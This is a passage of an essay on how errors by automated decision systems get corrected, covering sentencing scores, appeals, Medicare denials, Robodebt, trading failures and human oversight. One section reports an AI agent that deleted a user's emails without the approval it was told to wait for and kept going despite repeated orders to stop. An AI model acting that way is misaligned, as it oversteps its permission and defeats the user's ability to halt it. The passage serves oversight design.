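This also weakens Cofone and Strandburg's test where it would be most useful. Judges and companies that sell risk scores have reason to fear blame when a released offender commits a serious crime, but they face little blame for needless imprisonment. They are therefore likely to err towards prison. To detect that pattern, a regulator would have to count needless prison terms, which nobody can observe directly.

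### Diagnosis and sentencing compared

The table compares two errors in breast screening with a prison term that a judge imposed because a score overstated the defendant's risk.

| | False alarm at screening | Missed cancer | Needless prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the error comes to light | Further tests find no cancer | Symptoms or the next screening | Usually it never does |
| Speed of correction | As soon as the tests are complete | Often months or years | Months or years, if an appeal succeeds |
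| Who can reverse the decision | The doctors, without a hearing | The doctors, if treatment can still work | Usually a court |
| Harm that remains | Anxiety and lost time | Possibly disability or death | Time in prison and its effects on work and family |

Reversibility explains why people might accept an opaque system for recalling women to a clinic but not for sending defendants to prison. It can't explain why they might also tolerate missed cancers, which can do more permanent harm than a short prison term.

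Part of the explanation is that researchers can check a diagnostic system against later tests and deaths, whereas no later event can show that a sentence was right. Courts sentence people to punish them and to deter others, as well as to prevent them from reoffending. Even with a perfect forecast of reoffending, a judge would still have to decide how much punishment a burglar deserves. London's argument that proven accuracy can justify using an opaque system could at most support relying on the forecast, and selective labels make the forecast's accuracy hard to prove.

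Legitimacy is the rest of the explanation. A doctor normally tries to help the patient, who can refuse, whereas a court, claiming to act on the public's behalf, deliberately imposes hardship on someone who has no choice. The driving licence example suggests that legitimacy matters even when little harm is at stake, since drivers could reasonably demand to know the city's rule even though a clerk would restore any licence within the hour.

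Legitimacy therefore better explains why a court owes defendants reasons at all, though reversibility has more to do with when they need them. The drivers could wait until after a suspension to see the reasons for it, but a defendant needs to see and challenge the case for prison before the sentence begins. The licence office could also check only a sample of cases, while a court should examine every forecast that might lengthen a prison term.

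In practice, the difference in tolerance is smaller than this comparison implies. Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a score calculated by a secret method when sentencing a man to prison, because the judge also had other reasons for the sentence.

### Whether human judges are any more transparent

Defenders of algorithms argue that human decision-makers can be just as complex and mysterious, a point Vaassen attributes to Zerilli and colleagues. People rely on judges without knowing how their brains work, so on this view it would be a double standard to demand a full account of a program's inner workings. The Loomis case gives this argument some support. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but nobody could verify this, and even the judge may not have known whether it was true.

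But the law requires judges to state and defend their grounds, not to describe what happened in their brains. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning has made a legal error, and a higher court can also overturn a sentence that rests on false facts or improper factors. Similarly, Vredenburgh's right to explanation usually requires stating the rule and the reasons in its favour, and doesn't depend on discovering an official's real motives.

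A complex model could meet this standard if someone could state its general rule accurately enough to defend it. Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler model that imitates the complex one and has rules people can read. But the simpler model may differ from the complex one in unusual cases, and a defendant with an unusual history is one of the people most likely to need the explanation.

There may also be good reason to demand more of software than of judges. One judge's prejudices affect one courtroom, but Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, so a badly chosen weight could have affected thousands of people. Using the same program everywhere also makes it easier to investigate, because researchers can run it on many cases and compare the results if its owner lets them.

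None of this excuses Northpointe's choice to keep COMPAS secret. A state can refuse to buy such a score unless the vendor shows defendants and their experts how it is calculated.

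## Do appeals undo wrong decisions?

The case for tolerating opaque systems relies heavily on correcting their wrong decisions later. Most people who want a decision corrected have to appeal, so the strength of the case depends on how much of the harm appeals undo.

For errors that only an appeal can correct, the recovered share in the earlier formula is the product of three smaller shares:

r = a × s × h.

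Here a is the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, s is the share of those appeals that succeed, and h is the share of the harm that a successful appeal repairs. If people appeal 10% of a benefits office's wrong decisions, 80% of those appeals succeed, and each success repairs half the harm, then r is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%. The office could truthfully report that 80% of these appeals succeed, even though 96% of the harm from its wrong decisions remains.

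Because r is the product of the three shares, raising the highest one adds little. If the office in this example granted every deserving appeal, r would rise from 4% to 5%. If it persuaded twice as many people to appeal, r would rise to 8%. In the earlier example of a system that is wrong in 2% of cases and loses $10,000 each time, prior review was worth its cost unless later correction recovered at least 87.5% of the loss. Even if a, s and h were each 95%, r would be only about 86%, just below that threshold.

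### When a hearing can come after the loss

American courts face a version of this problem when an agency wants to stop a benefit before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments in New York City. The city gave recipients seven days' notice with reasons, and they could send in a written statement and ask a senior official to review the file. After the payments stopped, they could have a full hearing before an independent state officer. Anyone who won got back all the money the city had wrongly withheld.

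The Court held that the full repayment came too late, because a person with no other resources could lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting. It added that people who have to concentrate on finding daily food are less able to pursue an appeal. Stopping the payments therefore lowers a as well as h. The Court required a hearing before payments were stopped. Recipients could speak, question witnesses and bring a lawyer, and an impartial official would then give reasons for the decision. The Court accepted that the city would probably never recover what it paid in the meantime to people who turned out to be ineligible.

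In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped in 1972. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards
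- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

These factors resemble the terms of the earlier formula for prior review. The private interest is roughly the loss that remains after correction, L × (1 − r). The risk of error is p, the value of the safeguard depends on d, and the government's burden is c. The Court did not multiply them, and it said that cost alone could not decide the question.

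The outcomes differed mainly because of the first two factors. People do not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, so the Court thought recipients were more likely than welfare recipients to have savings, family earnings or other aid to live on. A hearing would also catch fewer errors in disability decisions, because these rested largely on doctors' reports, which an official can judge on paper, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth.

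The wait for a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not have returned the house. The majority reasoned that procedures should fit the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions. That is sensible for a rule that covers millions of people, but it lets an agency meet its constitutional duty and still leave some families with losses that no appeal can repair.

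### Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers

About 33 million Americans received their Medicare benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans in 2024. The insurers that run these plans often require patients to get approval for a treatment before they will pay for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for approval, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they appealed.

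The appeals don't show that about 80% of all the refusals were wrong, because a doctor is more likely to spend an afternoon on an appeal when the patient's case is strong. KFF also points out that the first request may have lacked a required document, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the information it had. But some patients with strong cases are probably too ill or too discouraged to appeal.

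Insurers reversed 9.3% of all refusals on appeal (11.5% × 80.7%). The share of wrong refusals they reversed depends on how many refusals were wrong, which the data do not show. The table gives this share for several possible rates of wrong refusal, assuming that every reversed refusal was wrong.

| Share of all refusals that were wrong | Share of wrong refusals that appeals reversed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
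| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 12% |

The published figures are consistent with both the first row, which an insurer could cite to defend the appeals process, and the last, which a critic could cite against it. A regulator could find out which row is closer to the truth by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

In a similar dispute in *Mathews*, Eldridge's supporters pointed out that officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after a first reconsideration. The Court preferred the rate for all denials, 12.2%, and treated it as the overall rate of error. But that figure counts every unappealed denial as correct, so it is too low if some people with good claims gave up.

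Reversal rates can also exaggerate the differences between kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

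HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the insurers reversed only 36% of the refusals that patients appealed for long-term care hospitals. The figure for inpatient rehabilitation was 43%. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that patients appealed about a third of refusals for both kinds of care. Appeals therefore reversed about 17% of all refusals for nursing facilities, 12% for long-term hospitals and 14% for rehabilitation. These shares differ much less than the reversal rates for appealed refusals. Perhaps patients appeal more weak cases when they appeal more often.

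KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analyses 2025 figures from only the largest insurers. It found that six Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The earlier series covered more insurers and included urgent requests, so the lower reversal rate doesn't show that appeals became less successful. Reversals were rarer in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes (47%) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers must send any refusal they uphold to an independent reviewer, which gives them a motive to look carefully first.

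None of these figures measures h. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, notes that even successful appeals delay care. A patient who needed therapy in the two weeks after an operation may recover less fully if it starts in the fifth week, even if the insurer then pays for all of it.

### The lawsuits over algorithmic refusals

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the companies used a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

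People normally have to complete Medicare's own appeals before they can go to court, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Snowbeck reports in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* that Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement because the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile. Humana, another large insurer facing a parallel lawsuit, objected to this reasoning. It argues in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that the successful appeals of the plaintiffs in its own case show that the process is not futile. Humana could be right that appeals often succeed (a high s) and Tunheim right that they come too late (a low h).

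The surviving claims in Minnesota are narrow. The plaintiffs say the insurer broke the promise in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules.

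The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request this, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence. Three of the nine plaintiffs listed in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) are the estates of people who have died, so a victory could bring them only money.

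According to Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, the plaintiffs allege that patients won more than 90% of the appeals they brought. Social media posts described by Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, misstated this as a "90% error rate" for the program. The inspector general found a similar success rate, 97%, for appeals against naviHealth's refusals of admission to nursing facilities. Neither success rate covers the refusals that patients accepted.

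### Repayment after Robodebt and MiDAS

The Australian program that became known as Robodebt ran from 2015 until November 2019. The welfare agency averaged people's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly, compared the averages with what they had reported every two weeks, and asked them to explain any difference. Many needed payslips from years earlier, and the agency could claim a debt from those who did not produce them.

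Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings, which were not public, but it kept using the method on other people for two more years. Each successful appeal corrected just one person's debt. The government gave up the method only when a claimant, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court, where it conceded that her debt was invalid.

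When the Federal Court approved a class settlement in June 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It refunded that money and cancelled the remaining debts. The settlement added A$112 million, less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

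The refunds returned people's money, and the later payments compensated them for some of the harm. But some harm could not be undone. A royal commission that reported in July 2023 heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It also spread people's earnings evenly over time and treated the resulting discrepancies as signs of fraud. It sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. Many people learned of the finding only when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30 days to appeal had passed.

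The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Unlike a reversal rate, this figure includes people who never appealed. The case also shows that an appeals process can formally exist for nearly two years without stopping a system that is wrong most of the time.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed people to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Refunds could return seized wages, but they could not undo the bankruptcies that the penalties had caused for some people.

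### Rights to contest and to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation may let software alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains that people in the contract and consent cases have the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Official guidance suggests that the organisation should carry out the review itself, but does not specify how.

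The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in terms the person can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough.

In February 2026, four new articles, 22A to 22D, replaced Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). They allow most automated decisions with significant effects, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The rules apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful.

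Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human helped make. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, who must believe that those effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but has no right under Article 86 to have the decision changed. The right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

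Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use their Article 86 right before then.

None of these provisions requires the organisation to suspend its decision while someone contests it. They also set no deadline for the review, although UK ministers can specify how and when organisations must provide the safeguards. An organisation could therefore comply with the right to contest and still answer after the correction window has closed.

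### Whether people can contest what they do not understand

If opacity makes errors harder to correct, an institution cannot excuse an opaque system by pointing to its appeals process.

Some evidence suggests that opacity has this effect. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that American states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users whose posts or accounts had been moderated by platforms. 230 of them appealed, and many of those who did had received no instructions or never got an answer. But in both cases people lacked basic information about the process, which an institution can provide without disclosing how its model works.

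The type of explanation also matters. Some explanations tell applicants what they could change to get a different result, such as paying off a credit card. Researchers have pointed out that such explanations assume the decision was correct, as Lyons and colleagues note. If a lender refuses an applicant because its file contains another person's unpaid loan, the applicant needs to see the file to find the error.

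A person who reviews the case afresh, however, does not have to explain the first decision. The reviewer can decide from the patient's records whether the patient needs a nursing facility, and ignore the software's recommendation. In Medicare, insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed, even though how nH Predict worked was still secret. Patients could therefore win without understanding the program, whatever part it played in those refusals.

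Cobbe and colleagues argue that explanations of models can leave too much of the work of understanding and challenging a system to the people it affects. A fresh review gives more of that work to the institution.

The reply is convincing where the reviewer can get independent evidence of the right answer, such as medical records or payslips. It works less well for predictions. A reviewer who doubts a defendant's risk score has no document that shows what the defendant will do, and may defer to the score. A fresh review also does nothing for people who never ask for one, so in the breakdown it can raise s without raising a.

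Greater transparency may not raise the appeal rate, a, by much either. Patients know when an insurer has refused to pay for their care, and their doctor usually disagrees with the refusal, yet they appeal only about one refusal in nine.

Fresh reviews can also hide a fault in the rule, because each reviewer can correct one result without asking what caused it. Robodebt, for example, kept running after Carney's rulings. An institution that relies on an opaque system therefore needs someone who can examine the model and look for patterns across cases, even if applicants do not need to understand the model themselves.

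### What makes an appeal effective

An institution can improve each of the three shares, though by different means.

| Feature of the appeal | Share it mainly raises |
|---|---|
| A notice that reaches the person, states the facts used and says how to appeal | Appealed (a) |
| Free help, and deadlines that start when the person learns of the decision | Appealed (a) |
| Automatic review of some decisions that nobody contests | Appealed (a), in effect |
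| An independent reviewer who looks at the evidence afresh | Successful (s) |
| Authority to overturn the result and to question the rule behind it | Successful (s) |
| Suspension of the decision until the review is complete | Harm repaired (h) |
| A ruling before the correction window closes | Harm repaired (h) |
| Repayment with interest and correction of every record that used the result | Harm repaired (h) |

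Canada's proposal that recourse be timely, effective and easy to access would affect all three shares. When an appeal reveals a faulty rule, the institution should also reopen similar cases so that people who did not appeal benefit too. Michigan eventually did this with its fraud findings, but only after it had taken money from the people it had accused.

Suspension probably does the most to protect people from decisions that take something away. If Michigan had waited to collect until an appeal was over, people who contested its findings in time would have kept their wages. But suspending an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment still leaves the patient without care. To protect the patient, the insurer would have to pay for the treatment during the appeal.

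Interim payments are expensive if most appeals fail. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed their denials at least partly in about four-fifths of appeals, so much of the money would have gone to care they later covered. That share would probably fall if interim payment were guaranteed, because patients with weaker cases would have more reason to appeal. The majority in *Mathews* expected most people to ask for a hearing if their benefits continued until it took place. An insurer could limit the cost by deciding appeals within a few days, which would also reduce the harm to patients who win.

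## Can a person stop the system in time?

An appeal begins after a decision has taken effect, and some harm is complete before anyone could file one. To prevent that harm, somebody watching the system has to step in, and whether they can depends first on speed. Override latency has three parts: the time to notice a fault, the time to decide what to do and the time the intervention takes to work. Counting from the moment the system goes wrong, the sum has to be shorter than the correction window, W:

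t(notice) + t(decide) + t(effect) < W.

In a collision the harm happens all at once, so an override that comes slightly late prevents none of it. When harm builds up over time, a late override still prevents part of it. If a fault does steady damage for 40 minutes, stopping it after 10 would have prevented 75% of the damage.

| System | Correction window | What tends to take longest |
|---|---|---|
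| A car that hands control to its driver | Seconds, until a collision | Looking up and understanding the road |
| A program that trades shares | Minutes, while losses grow | Finding out what is wrong |
| A filter that freezes bank accounts | Days, until the rent is due | Getting the bank to act |

In the last row, as at Wells Fargo, most of the delay comes after the customer notices the freeze. If the bank takes two weeks to lift it, the money comes too late for someone with rent due in ten days. An employee with the authority to release the money would help that customer more than faster software would.

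### Taking over an automated car

Some automated cars let the driver watch a video until the car asks for help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. It compiled 520 average times between a request or hazard and the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

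Drivers who were holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who weren't. Drivers also took longer when they were given more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long people chose to take rather than how long they needed.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants may have taken much longer than average, and that the analysis did not measure how well anyone drove after taking over.

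*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, proposes looking at the "takeover buffer", the time available minus the time the driver needs. In one experiment it cites, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times followed a bell curve, about 7% of such drivers would need more than seven seconds, a common warning time in experiments. Real takeover times include more very slow responses than a bell curve would.

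In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended warning time for drivers ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Longer warnings are not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early one for a false alarm.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157, don't guarantee any particular warning time. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop itself. That is more than three times the average takeover time, but the danger may be much less than ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, the car must issue the request early enough to stop by itself if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it only has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may start stopping immediately.

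At 130 km/h, a car that kept its speed for ten seconds and then braked at the rules' normal limit would need about 19 seconds and more than 500 metres to stop. The rules therefore require the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver, and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how a system can detect a problem but warn its driver too late to intervene. The EDPS recounts that the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show on her phone when the car hit a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, about twice the average takeover time. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond, though an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian unaided.

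Driverless cars need a different safeguard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that these rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the system is safe enough. So people do much of the checking before the car reaches the road.

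A person can still supervise such cars remotely. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) describe a supervisor who monitors a fleet, chooses routes and sends help, while each vehicle makes its own time-critical decisions. They ask whether there is always a "safe state" that the supervisor can put a vehicle into. A car that stops in a fast lane, for example, may still be in danger.

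### Faults in share trading

On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall partly to a program that was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price or time. They described how other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth while buyers withdrew. The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and the price steadied.

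A driver can take the wheel in five seconds, but that is hardly enough time for a trader to work out why a market is falling. The five-second trading pause probably helped because it interrupted the selling and gave buyers a chance to return, without anyone having to diagnose the problem first.

Individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and some changed hands for a penny. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The exchanges already had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades, but they chose the 60% threshold after the event. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who had sold at $17 did not.

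The SEC approved fixed thresholds for canceling trades later that year. When a disruption affected more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel trades priced at least 30% away from a reference price. Exchanges also began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A pause gives people more time to correct an error, because losses stop growing while they investigate.

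Two years later, an accident at the trading firm Knight Capital tested these arrangements. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers before the market opened on 1 August 2012, but missed the eighth. Orders reaching that server activated old code that did not register when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

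Knight took too long at every stage of overriding its trading software. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once staff knew something was wrong, they had to find the cause while the losses grew. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

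The new trading pauses did little to help. They didn't apply in the first fifteen minutes of the trading day, and most of the stocks never moved far enough to trigger one. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, using the 30% threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported that Knight asked the SEC to let it undo more trades, and that the SEC refused.

The rule is strict for a good reason. The people on the other side of Knight's trades had traded at prices that mostly looked normal, and some had probably made further trades based on those. Cancelling everything would have shifted Knight's loss onto people who had made no mistake. As with a foreclosed house that someone else has bought, the involvement of third parties limited what anyone could fairly undo.

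An automatic limit would have helped Knight far more than a faster committee. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Together, these positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have acted almost at once.

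Stopping the system did not leave Knight in a safe state, because the firm still held the positions and had to get rid of them at a loss.

### An agent that kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how she had lost control of an AI agent. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer at her home, to suggest which emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent condensed its record of the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

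Yue saw on her phone that the agent was deleting messages, and told it several times to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down.

Yue had noticed the fault quickly and decided at once. The delay came in the last stage, between her order and its taking effect. A message typed to an agent is more text for the model to interpret, and the model may overlook or misread it. Ending the program doesn't depend on the model. Yue's experience suggests that the kind of stop button the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems should bypass the model and work from wherever the user is likely to be.

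The harm from stopping an agent too slowly depends on what the agent has been doing. Many email services keep deleted messages in a bin for about thirty days. An agent that only moves messages there leaves its user weeks to retrieve them, but the user may have no time to do so if the agent also empties the bin. Removing the agent's permission to empty the bin could therefore protect the user better than a faster stop button.

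### Military targeting

In a lethal strike, the time to intervene ends when the attacker can no longer call off or divert the weapon. If the strike is later found to be a mistake, the families of those killed can receive at most compensation. Nearly all the protection therefore has to come from checks before the launch.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds, which seems too short for anyone to check a target properly.

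But the average doesn't measure review time, because many teams can work in parallel. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have checked some targets before the war began. To judge the quality of review, an investigator would need to know how long people spent on each target, what information they had and how many proposed targets they rejected.

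One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

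These accounts don't establish how much the software contributed. If the main cause was old information, more time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look for newer information. If someone did give a warning and others ignored it, a faster system for spotting errors would not have helped, because the error had already been noticed and the failure was in the decision that followed.

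### Whether people intervene well

A person who steps in on time can still make the wrong decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the great majority of research gives little reason to think people can reliably provide any of these safeguards.

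Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system and check its output less carefully. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. People also override systems when they shouldn't. In several American jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and they were harsher towards black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

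The selective labels problem makes the evidence about detention harder to interpret than the evidence about facial recognition, because judges who overrode the tool may sometimes have been right. The difference in how judges treated defendants with the same score is more troubling, although the judges may have seen relevant facts that the score left out.

A human reviewer can do more harm by overturning correct decisions than they prevent by correcting wrong ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the 200 errors fixes 120. If the same reviewer overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they create 196 new errors, and the public would have been better off without the review. For a system that is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would fix 1,200 errors and create only 160. Human review is therefore most likely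 to help when the system makes many errors, but a high error rate may also be a reason not to use the system at all.

Green worries that human oversight makes such systems look acceptable. A vendor can admit that its product makes mistakes and point to the official who is supposed to catch them. If the official misses one, the vendor and the agency can blame the official.

Agreement rates alone don't show whether officials are checking a system's recommendations. The EDPS cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The recommendations may have been right that often, or the officers may have accepted them without checking. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to look at cases where the system was wrong.

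### What training, authority and time can do

Green mentions an encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A study found that they overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. They had details from the reports as well as the score, and their supervisors had full discretion over which cases to pursue. This suggests that people can catch errors when they have independent information and the power to act on it, though one agency's success doesn't show how common these conditions are.

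Training can help too. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took control about a second faster the second time. Research cited by the EDPS found that people who encounter a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias. In airport security, this training can continue on the job. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable times, then immediately tells operators whether they caught them. This keeps operators alert and lets their employer measure how many threats they miss.

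Better warnings can shorten the time people need to notice a problem. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to takeover times about 65% shorter, and displays projected in the driver's line of sight to times about 15% shorter. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts had a smaller benefit of about 0.6 seconds. Sound and vibration worked much better than a visual signal alone, perhaps because a driver who is reading won't see a light on the dashboard.

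Formal authority to overrule an AI is not enough if an employer discourages people from using that authority. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, described by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations either from an AI designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. During Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials could in theory reject a false debt, but managers set targets for how many notices the officials issued.

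A second reviewer can catch some of what the first misses. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But they probably won't be independent if the second sees the first's answer, or if both see the system's recommendation before they form a view. The EDPS therefore describes arrangements in which the two reviewers work separately, or a reviewer records a judgment before seeing the system's recommendation.

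All of these ways to improve the decision take time, which people may not have. A benefits office with a week to spare can get a separate second opinion, but waiting for one would have cost Knight millions of dollars. When time is short, an organisation can have the system pause automatically at a preset limit, so that people can then take as long as they need. This works only if pausing is safe, as it usually is for a trading program but not for a ventilator.

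Before an agency puts an algorithm into use, Green would require the agency to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed human checks work, and get public approval. This would delay some useful systems, but the delay seems reasonable where the consequences of a wrong decision are severe and hard to undo.

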